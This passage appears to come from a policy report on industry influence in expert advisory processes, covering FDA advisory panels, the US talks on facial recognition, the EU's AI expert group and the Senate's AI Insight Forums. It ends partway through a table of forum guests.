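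Other researchers have found weaker or different effects. A 2009 study by the consultancy ERG, done for the FDA and partly with Lurie's data, found no statistically significant link between members' conflicts and their votes from 2001 to 2008, according to a summary in The Milbank Quarterly, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) found that conflicts were weakly linked to votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but found the reverse under a broader one. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and call the evidence on members' votes mixed. The safest reading seems to be that members with exclusive ties have a small bias.

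### Whether exclusion would change the outcome

Excluding every member with a financial tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 of the meetings that Lurie's team examined and more favourable at eight, but it would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting.

Members with conflicts of interest can decide a close vote. In 2005 a panel considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the members who had taken fees, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. That meeting fell outside Lurie's study period. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review of three cancer immunotherapies in which one of six outcomes would have changed if the FDA had not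 allowed members with conflicts to take part.

Excluding advisers with industry ties also removes expertise, because companies tend to hire people who know the subject. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that advisers with ties publish more and win more research grants. In their model, these advisers are more likely to vote yes but are also more skilled, and removing the ties changes the votes only slightly. Cooper and Riskind found that after Congress passed a law that in effect kept out members with conflicts, the average expertise on the panels fell sharply and votes for approval went up, the opposite of what supporters of such a law would expect.

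Canen and Iaryczower tested other ways to improve the panels, using a model built from the transcripts of all FDA committee meetings between 2007 and 2020. In their simulations, replacing the members with government scientists or with researchers from top institutions did not consistently help, and cutting the time for questions usually made the recommendations less accurate. Members apparently learn a good deal beyond the documents they receive beforehand by questioning the sponsor and the FDA's specialists in the same room. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what members want and how they learn.

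### The people who speak for patients

Panels also hear from the public, whose testimony has a much stronger link with money. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. PharmaVoice reported an analysis of 1,481 testimonies which found that 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, though the FDA only encourages disclosure. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which sponsors had flown speakers to the meeting.

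Companies can also have indirect ties to the patient and consumer representatives on the panel. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Many representatives never mentioned the affiliation at the meeting, and only about 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers such ties. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but it does show that a seat reserved for the public may not go to someone independent of industry.

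### Changing the rules on membership

US rules on conflicts of interest among advisory committee members have changed several times. The FDA began to require more detailed disclosure in 2002, Congress set limits on members with conflicts in 2007, and a 2012 law relaxed those limits. In April 2025 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve on advisory committees except where a statute requires it. The FDA described their membership as a "cozy relationship" that worried many Americans.

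The change was smaller than it sounded. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* pointed out that industry representatives already had no vote and that a 1997 law requires most of their seats. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* cites Kanter's guess that the FDA could remove them only from committees created before that law. The voting studies examined the ties of consultants and speakers, who are not company employees.

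In 2026 a government's own preferences influenced an advisory panel. The FDA convened the panel to discuss peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that some of the chosen experts promoted the products. In July the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, although *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) noted a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. Barring company employees from a panel does not keep it impartial if the officials who choose its members favour one result.

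In September 2026, after Makary had left, the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies on its committees. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that the agency had another temporary head. The people who choose among the applicants may therefore not be those who launched the search.

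### What carries over to AI

Much of this evidence is about how experts and institutions behave, and there is little reason to think that AI specialists behave differently. The studies suggest checking whether each independent expert listed by a forum works with one developer or several, and looking most closely at those who sit on a single company's advisory board. Excluding everyone with industry ties could do more harm in AI than in medicine, because people at a few firms hold so much of the knowledge about the most capable models.

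The dispute over the mice applies even more directly to AI. Governments and developers are now designing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and someone has to check that those tests work. Like a drug company, a developer has reason to worry about false alarms, which could delay a profitable release. If developers choose the cases for the check, a government should count how many involve a real danger that the test ought to detect.

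The largest difference between drug and AI regulation is the regulator's power. A drug company cannot sell a medicine until the regulator has reviewed its trial and animal data and approved it. The FDA could insist on a replacement for the mouse study because it could refuse any drug submitted without one. It could also discover that the p53 mouse studies were failing, because many companies had to submit their results and officials could compare them with the rat studies. Most AI authorities can neither block a release nor demand the underlying test data. They may see one developer's results under a voluntary arrangement and never learn that a test has missed the same danger in several companies' models.

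Drug companies also bring evidence to ICH because they will later need the regulators' approval. An AI developer can usually release a model regardless of what a forum decides, so it can stay away, or attend and share little, without losing access to the market.

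## Facial recognition: the US talks that privacy groups left

In February 2014, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. The NTIA had far less power over companies than a drug regulator has. The advocates walked out in June 2015, and a year later the remaining participants, mostly from industry, agreed on a much weaker document.

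### How the talks were meant to work

The talks grew out of the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, seven principles from 2012 that Congress had not made law. The administration hoped that negotiated codes would put the principles into practice in the meantime. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the agency's record of the talks, gives the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code". No company would have to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could take action against a company that adopted it and then broke it.

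NTIA hosted and moderated the meetings but left the drafting to the participants, who had to reach consensus. They proposed uses for the code to cover and submitted text, such as a set of best practices from the International Biometrics Industry Association and an ethical framework from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Companies therefore shared the agenda and the drafting with their critics, which made the talks more balanced than the drug talks at ICH, where no patient group had a seat.

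At the second meeting, NTIA steered the group towards commercial uses only, and the restriction stayed despite objections. According to Next TV's *NTIA*, the ACLU and the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, argued that commercial and government uses were too intertwined to separate, partly because companies share data with the government.

Many companies that used facial recognition did not come to the talks. At the April 2014 meeting, someone asked the industry representatives to bring in people who could explain how the technology worked in current and future products. IAPP's *Can a Facial Recognition Code of Conduct Be Built* reports that the representatives scoffed, and that some said companies would not want to reveal products before launch. NTIA's record lists a presentation by a biometrics consultancy, but other speakers came from the FTC, the federal standards agency NIST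 and the French data protection authority. Companies seem to have shared little at the talks that only they knew.

### The dispute over consent

Before the June 2015 meeting, participants had still not settled two large questions, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA stakeholders to discuss commercial facial recognition technology*. The first was whether a company could use facial recognition on people who had not made any choice about it. The second was whether to exempt the prevention of fraud and theft.

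The advocates first proposed a general rule that companies should get permission, with exceptions. When industry representatives would not agree, the advocates proposed that companies ask only before identifying a stranger by name on a public street, according to Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law's privacy centre, quoted in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. The two sides did not agree on this narrower rule either.

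On 16 June 2015, nine advocates withdrew from the talks. Bedoya signed their statement in a personal capacity, and the others represented the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for Digital Democracy, Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Action and Consumer Watchdog. In the statement, published by EFF (2015), they noted that people can change a password but not the dimensions of their face. They called the view that companies "never need to ask permission" contrary to consumers' expectations, current industry practice and existing state law. They also hoped their departure would prompt a rethink of such talks as a way of making privacy rules.

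NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, replied that it hoped the groups would return but that it would carry on without them. In its statement, included in a news report reposted by Consumer Watchdog (2015), it predicted consensus on transparency, notice, data security and "meaningful control" over the sharing of face data. NetChoice also worried about overregulation. *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort* (Eggerton) quotes its objection to a rule that would make people get written consent from friends and family before tagging them in personal albums.

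The album example is a reasonable objection to a broad consent rule, but it hardly applies to the advocates' narrower proposal, which concerned companies the person had never heard of. The advocates also describe industry as a single bloc. A few determined opponents can block a text that needs consensus, so the failure to agree does not show how many companies would have rejected the narrow rule.

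### The 2016 document

NTIA said it was disappointed and continued the meetings. On 15 June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. The document is about three pages long and lets each company decide how to apply it.

| Issue | Position during the talks | 2016 document |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to identify someone | Advocates wanted it at least for strangers in public | Companies are "encouraged" to consider whether enrolment is "voluntary or involuntary" |
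| Sharing face data | NetChoice offered control over sharing with anyone who would not otherwise have access | Companies are "encouraged" to offer control over sharing with outside parties that lack the data |
| Fraud and theft prevention | Undecided | Out of scope |
| Keeping and deleting data | Participants had drafted issue papers on time limits and withdrawal from databases | Companies should generally describe their practices, including any deletion process they offer |

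A company could follow the document and still enrol people, meaning add their faces to a database, without their consent. The clause on sharing is very close to what NetChoice had offered a year earlier, though that doesn't prove NetChoice wrote it. The companies conceded nothing on the question that led the privacy groups to leave.

The document was also no longer the enforceable code that NTIA had announced. It has no procedure for a company to sign up, and most of its provisions only encourage companies to act, which leaves the FTC with few promises to enforce. The Consumer Technology Association and the Interactive Advertising Bureau welcomed the result, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. Most of the groups that had left complained in a joint statement, reproduced in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016),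 that under these practices "consumers have no say".

### Why the companies could refuse

Law professor Margot Kaminski explains the weakness of the talks with an idea from contract law, the penalty default. This is a rule that applies if the parties don't reach an agreement, and lawmakers make it unattractive to at least one party so that party has a reason to negotiate and reveal what it knows. In *When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016), she argues that NTIA struggled to get expertise and participation from industry because the United States had so little federal privacy law and enforcement. If the talks failed, companies could continue as before.

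In an invented example, a trade association and a privacy group are negotiating a code that requires consent. With no rule, the companies' use of facial recognition is worth 10 to them, and the privacy group gets 0. The code would be worth 7 to the companies and 8 to the group, and a strict law would be worth 4 to the companies and 10 to the group.

Each side compares the code with what it can expect if the talks fail, which depends on *p*, the chance of a strict law. Without a deal, the companies can expect 10 − 6*p* and the privacy group 10*p*.

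| Chance of a strict law | Companies' value without a deal | Group's value without a deal | Consent code (worth 7 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | Companies refuse |
| 15% | 9.1 | 1.5 | Companies refuse |
| 60% | 6.4 | 6 | Both accept |
| 90% | 4.6 | 9 | Group refuses |

The companies accept the consent code only if the chance that Congress passes a law is above 50%, and the privacy group accepts it only if that chance is below 80%. When the chance is 0% or 15%, better arguments from the privacy group would not change the companies' answer unless they also changed what the companies expected Congress to do.

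The example can also explain the walkout. Suppose a law is worth 10 to the privacy group and has a 15% chance of passing, and the companies offer a weak code that only requires notices, worth 1 to the group. If signing the code would end the pressure for a law, the group would give up an expected 1.5 to gain 1, so it would do better by leaving.

Before the talks began, two other law professors, Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012), predicted much of this in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct*. They told NTIA that companies develop and follow voluntary codes far more readily when they face a "credible threat" of stricter regulation, and that this threat was absent. They also described a free-rider problem that the example leaves out. A company that signs a code exposes itself to FTC action if it breaks the code, while a rival that doesn't sign avoids that risk.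 So a company that would accept an industry-wide consent rule may still refuse to adopt one first.

The administration had cited internet standards bodies as a precedent for its talks. Rubinstein and Hirsch thought the comparison strained, because a company whose product does not work with the rest of the internet goes out of business, so it has to care about the standard. They preferred environmental agreements in Europe and Japan, which industries negotiate with regulators in place of existing or threatened rules. They proposed that the FTC treat the privacy principles as binding on everyone, so that following a negotiated code would protect a company from enforcement.

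Kaminski adds that industry may see the talks themselves as the penalty, because they could lead to new obligations, and so may be reluctant to take part or adopt the result. That would fit with so many users of the technology being absent in April 2014, although reluctance to discuss unreleased products also explains it.

### The earlier code for mobile apps

NTIA's first privacy talks, on mobile apps, did produce a code, the *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013), which set out short notices telling users what data an app collected and shared. Notices were a much easier subject than consent, because a company could publish one without changing what it did with the data.

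Even so, a critical account published by Consumer Watchdog says the talks ended in a vote with no clear consensus, after which the small group of drafters "simply declared victory". Consumer Federation of America rejected the code in *CFA on the NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013) because the notices would not explain how companies used data beyond what the app needed to function.

Few participants agreed to adopt the code, according to the National Law Review. A year after the talks ended, Strickling (2014), the head of NTIA, praised organizations that had released or tested notices. *Statement from Assistant Secretary Strickling on Enhanced Privacy Notices* names five: the software company Intuit, the mobile security company Lookout, the privacy certification company TRUSTe and two associations of app developers. The list may be incomplete, but it is very short for an industry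 with so many apps. Susan Grant, who represented the Consumer Federation of America in both sets of talks, wrote when she left the second that companies had "no incentive" to accept anything that might constrain their business.

### The law in Illinois

Illinois had already required consent since its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face, it must tell them in writing and get their written release. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Texas also requires consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its law. The two states' laws covered one in eight Americans, according to a count quoted by The Intercept (2015).

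The Illinois law affected the kind of product that NetChoice had wanted to protect. In 2015, Illinois users sued Facebook over a tool that suggested names for the faces in uploaded photos. Facebook paid $650 million to settle, and in 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Rising public concern and unclear regulation elsewhere also contributed to the shutdown.

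The case of Clearview AI came closer to what the advocates had feared in 2015. The company had built a face database from billions of images on the internet, which let its customers identify a stranger from a photo. The ACLU sued under the Illinois law in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, a national limit that 16 months of talks in Washington had not produced.

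The law also gave some support to industry's warnings about overregulation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, which estimated its possible liability at $17 billion. The legislature limited damages the following year.

### Whether leaving helped

By walking out, the advocates lost any remaining influence over the smaller questions. In December 2014, participants were discussing how long companies could keep face data and how people could withdraw from a database. The 2016 document includes neither a time limit nor a right to withdraw. Companies might have refused both anyway, but few of the remaining participants had a reason to press for them.

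NTIA's parallel talks on drones give a rough idea of what the privacy groups might have achieved by staying. The ACLU also objected to the drone text, which it found too weak on consent, sharing data with third parties and how long companies could keep data. It complained, too, that Amazon had led industry's negotiation of the text. Drones raise different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes it seem less likely that the advocates gave up a strong facial recognition code by leaving.

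Because they had left, the privacy groups could say that they had not agreed. Bedoya told Next TV that the multistakeholder process was no longer "multi" without consumer groups, and in 2016 NTIA could report only that "a group of stakeholders" had reached consensus. The groups then used the document as evidence that the country needed legislation. Congress has been slow to accept that argument. Pequignot's *Unregulated and Unacceptable* (2025), a law journal review of the technology, still had "unregulated" in its title ten years after the walkout.

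The advocates probably lost little by walking out in 2015, because the companies had already refused what the advocates cared about most. It is harder to see what they gained. The Illinois law was already seven years old, and the ACLU could have sued Clearview even if it had stayed in the talks. The companies lost little more than the appearance of agreement. A walkout may matter more where a law already backs the negotiation, as one did when some groups later left the talks on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

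## The EU's expert group on AI, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy advice. The US talks on facial recognition had taken place with little prospect of a law, but the Commission proposes the EU's laws, so its experts could expect some of their ideas to end up in one. However, according to a footnote in its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group's work would "not bind the Commission to any specific follow up".

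### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission sought up to 30 members and reported that nearly 500 people and organisations applied. Those who applied as independent individuals had to declare any conflicts of interest. Others applied to represent an organisation or a shared interest. The Commission's digital department chose the members and promised to balance the interests "as far as possible".

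Companies with seats included Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW and the online retailer Zalando, as listed in VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, was also a member.

In slides for the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta added the trade associations to the companies and reached 26, half the group. By their count, the software company SAP had three voices: its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, of which it was a member, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

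Counts also vary because members left and others replaced them. According to Commissioner Breton's answer to a question from Parliament (Breton, 2022), the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The ten "civil society" members on Metzinger's slide therefore probably included those from public bodies.

Breton said that the group's two tasks went well beyond ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. This is a reasonable argument for including some companies, but it does not show how many were needed. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that, according to internal documents, the original plan was to have more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only after another union body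 gave up its place.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions that took money from large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher in the group. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest, and Renda said Google had played no part in selecting him. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who studies the industry's lobbying, thought the money need not change anyone's mind, because academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for it. The studies of drug advisory panels could not separate this kind of self-selection from the effect of payment either. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

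### Who wrote what

The Commission hosted the meetings, supplied the secretariat, paid travel costs, chose the members and set the tasks. It also appointed the chair, former Nokia executive Ala-Pietilä, on the group's recommendation. Researchers led the two working groups, Nozha Boujemaa on ethics and Barry O'Sullivan on policy. The group produced four documents.

| Document | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
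| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | April 2019 | Principles, seven requirements and a trial list of questions for developers |
| Policy and Investment Recommendations | June 2019 | 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states |
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI | July 2020 | The list of questions, revised after organisations had tried it |
| Sectoral Considerations | July 2020 | The recommendations applied to government, health care and manufacturing |

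People from companies and their associations did some of the writing. Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for Zalando, worked with Metzinger on the uses of AI that the EU should rule out. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director-general of DigitalEurope, shared responsibility for drafting the assessment list as its co-rapporteur (DIGITALEUROPE, *AI Ethics guidelines*, 2019). DigitalEurope's members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC were jointly responsible for the proposals on regulation.

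When Google's representative suggested copying a passage from the company's own ethics principles into the guidelines, other members refused. Company knowledge was clearly useful for the assessment list, because the questions had to make sense to people who build and buy AI systems. But engineers at a retailer or a car maker have no special insight into whether the EU should permit a government to score its citizens.

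### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The disputed passage began as a list of AI uses that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, Metzinger and Bergmann listed research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. According to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, a leaked early draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", about uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

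On 18 December 2018 the Commission published the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment. The draft lists the same four subjects under a new heading, "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how much concern each subject deserved, and they asked the public for views. The new section reads as a weighing of harms and benefits. On weapons, for example, it warns of an uncontrollable arms race, then adds that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage.

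The European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. Microsoft had no seat of its own, but its director of EU government affairs praised the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". The remark appears in *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 Wired article.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the new heading and were a little firmer on some points. The draft had warned about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities. The final version extended the warning to private actors and added that anyone who scores citizens needs a clear justification. Under the final version, developers should also not proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. This rule could stop a project, but developers decide when it applies.

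The passage changed most before the public saw any draft. It changed little between the December text and the April text that followed the consultation.

According to EUobserver, Ala-Pietilä had earlier told Metzinger, after several meetings, to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed.

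These accounts come from members who lost the argument. The drafts show that the wording changed, and Microsoft's comment shows that at least one large company liked the change, but Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum. Bergmann's part in writing the list suggests that the members from companies did not all want the same thing.

Such an ultimatum could work because the group's rules called for consensus. Members could instead have voted by simple majority, and the losing side would have had the right to attach its reasons to the document. But business held about half the seats, so the supporters of red lines could hardly count on winning. The Commission also wanted companies to endorse the guidelines voluntarily, which would have been awkward if they had walked out during the drafting. In the US talks on facial recognition, the privacy groups left and the companies continued without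 them.

Academics also threatened to withdraw. The December draft had a passage on long-term risks, including an AI system that repeatedly improves itself and drifts away from human values. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed. The final guidelines kept a short general paragraph and moved the examples to a footnote, with a note that many members consider them unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), an outside researcher, describes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* how he helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut. People worried about catastrophic risk thus had direct access to the drafting through Metzinger and Tallinn, but lost mainly to other academics.

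### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger made the term "ethics washing" familiar in this dispute. He defined it on his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He thought governments did it as well as companies. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes the practice as a market in which companies are the buyers and university ethics laboratories are the suppliers.

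In a newspaper article, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contains extracts from the article.

Bonefeld-Dahl answered that the group was very diverse and its work balanced, and that Europe had to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation. A Commission spokesperson pointed to the members' range of disciplines, views and countries, and said there were few ethicists because the work was not only about ethics. EUobserver printed no answer from Ala-Pietilä. Christoph Lütge, who was outside the group and headed a Facebook-funded ethics centre in Munich, replied in Times Higher Education that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever a company's motives.

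The guidelines contain a disclaimer that they are no substitute for regulation. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, took the same view. Her paper *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents the guidelines as one step towards a suitable system of governance.

The charge that work on ethics delayed legislation has some support. The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but a tight deadline would have had the same effect without anyone intending it. The charge that ethics replaced law looks wrong in hindsight, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. It is hard to tell whether the ethics stage slowed the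 law down, because a new Commission took office in between, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation before she took over at the end of 2019.

### The policy recommendations

The group's second document, its recommendations of June 2019, reversed part of the retreat within three months. It called for a ban on the mass scoring of citizens and for limits on mass surveillance, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), which described much of the rest as vague, with many calls for further study.

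Members and outsiders disagreed about what was wrong with the document. The digital rights group Access Now, which had a seat on the panel, concluded in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Pachl called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics* (Chivot, 2019), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, welcomed the measures on skills, research and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), but argued that the group had put too much weight on ethics and missed a chance to propose changes to the EU's data protection law.

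The legal scholar Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised how the group framed AI, whom it included and which kinds of expertise it relied on. He also faulted it for barely acknowledging power and infrastructure, meaning the data, computing capacity and platforms on which other users of AI depend. A rule about whether a single system is trustworthy does little about a company that controls the infrastructure everybody else has to use.

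His criticism is harder to test than the story of the red lines. Somebody wrote the phrase "red lines" into a draft and somebody else removed it, so there is a record. If nobody proposed discussing the market power of Google or Microsoft, no draft would show the subject being removed. Large technology companies had an obvious interest in avoiding it, but ethicists and computer scientists might also have overlooked it. The Commission had also asked the group for advice on AI, and other officials were responsible for competition.

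### What reached the AI Act

The Commission did not adopt all of its experts' advice. A draft of its White Paper on AI, leaked in January 2020, suggested a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public spaces. The version published in February 2020 called only for a "broad European debate". Veale told MIT Technology Review that early Commission drafts are often bolder than the final text for tactical reasons, so the leak may overstate what the Commission intended. Two members of the group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its experts.

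The proposal for the AI Act was stricter, with four categories of prohibited practice, including social scoring by public authorities. In May 2021 von der Leyen (2021) wrote to members of the European Parliament that the unconditional use of remote biometric identification in public places was "particularly intrusive". Parliament pressed for more bans during the negotiations, and the Act adopted in 2024 prohibits eight practices. The table tracks the four original red lines.

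| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy | Banned for governments and companies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | "Strong concerns" unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; many other uses allowed under strict conditions |
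| AI that hides what it is | People must know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with AI | A duty to inform people, but no ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for Parliament's call for a common binding position | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |

The softening lasted on some points but not others. The Act bans social scoring, and unlike the first proposal, it applies the ban to companies too. Its rules on facial recognition fall between the two positions. The Act also bans practices that were not on Metzinger's list, such as building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, as Clearview AI had done. Metzinger had predicted in April 2019 that only the next Commission could realistically draw red lines, which proved correct for scoring.

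The guidelines had a more direct effect on the rest of the Act. According to EUobserver, the Commission used five of the group's seven requirements in its proposal. It left out two, and a footnote explained that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". The preamble of the final Act lists all seven and encourages developers to apply them voluntarily. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission later gave a presentation describing the guidelines as one of the steps that led to the proposal.

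*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, treats the expert group as one channel of influence among several. It says that large technology companies also lobbied the Commission directly to let developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The AI Act allows this for most high-risk systems. But the EU has long let manufacturers of many products do the same, so the Commission might have chosen this method without any lobbying.

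The red lines are a weak case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. If Metzinger's account is accurate, industry intended the change and acted effectively to get it, but policy on social scoring later moved the other way. The long-term risks that academics had pushed into a footnote also returned to policy. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a later group of independent experts drafted the code that sets out how.

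### Business seats in EU expert groups

Complaints about business dominance began before the AI group was set up. In 2014 trade union federations and Corporate Europe Observatory argued that industry dominated the Commission's expert groups and that this could damage EU decisions. They wanted new rules on balance, secrecy and how people apply, according to Statewatch's *EU expert groups dominated by corporate interest, say NGOs*. Also in 2014, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the groups' balance and openness.

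In May 2016 the Commission adopted new rules for all its expert groups, which also applied to the AI group. Because of them, the Commission published an open call, asked individual members to declare their interests and had to publish agendas and minutes. Critics had asked for much of this. But the rules did not set a share of seats for any interest group, and business still got about half.

Seat numbers alone do not measure influence. A bloc with half the seats can prevent a majority against it if it votes together, but this one evidently did not always agree. Under consensus, a much smaller bloc could also have stopped a text if the others believed it would leave the group. Adding civil society seats would probably have changed the policy recommendations, where members had to choose among many proposals, more than it would have changed the outcome on the red lines.

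The Commission has since separated expert advice from the representation of interests. Candidates for the scientific panel that advises on enforcement of the AI Act had to be independent of any AI provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts AI scientific panel*. The Commission has appointed 60 people to the panel and set up a separate advisory forum, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Companies may join the forum. The panel's advice will be easier to trust than a text that a trade association helped to draft, but its members will have to ask developers for information that only developers have.

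## The US Senate's closed AI forums of 2023

Guests at the US Senate's AI Insight Forums had a smaller role than the EU's experts. They talked for a few hours, and the senators who hosted them wrote the policy roadmap that followed. The hosts were Democrats Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They chose the topics and guests, moderated the nine meetings between September and December 2023, and published the roadmap in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. More than 150 people took part, all by invitation.

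Companies were prominent guests but held none of the six roles that define a co-convened forum. The series is therefore a test of how much companies can influence policy through access alone.

The hosts kept out the press and the public. More than sixty-five senators attended the first forum but could not ask questions, according to Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that some of the guests also had reservations about the private setting and the technology industry's large presence.

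In the roadmap, the four senators defended the format on the grounds that AI did not fit within any one committee's remit and that they wanted people who seldom meet to challenge each other candidly. They meant the forums to complement the Senate's ordinary hearings. Candour may well have improved the discussions, but outsiders know them only through official remarks, the guests' written statements and what people told reporters afterwards. The roadmap does not link to written statements for the first forum, which had the most famous guests.

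### Who the senators invited

The roadmap's appendix lists the guests at each forum. It has 174 entries but covers 169 people, because five attended twice. The table groups the entries by the affiliation listed in the appendix. "Business" covers companies, investors, consultancies, law firms and trade associations. The table counts former leaders under the institution they led, and university research centres as universities.

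| Forum (2023) | Business | Unions | Universities | Think tanks and non-profits | Officials and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural, 13 September | 19 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| Innovation, 24 October | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
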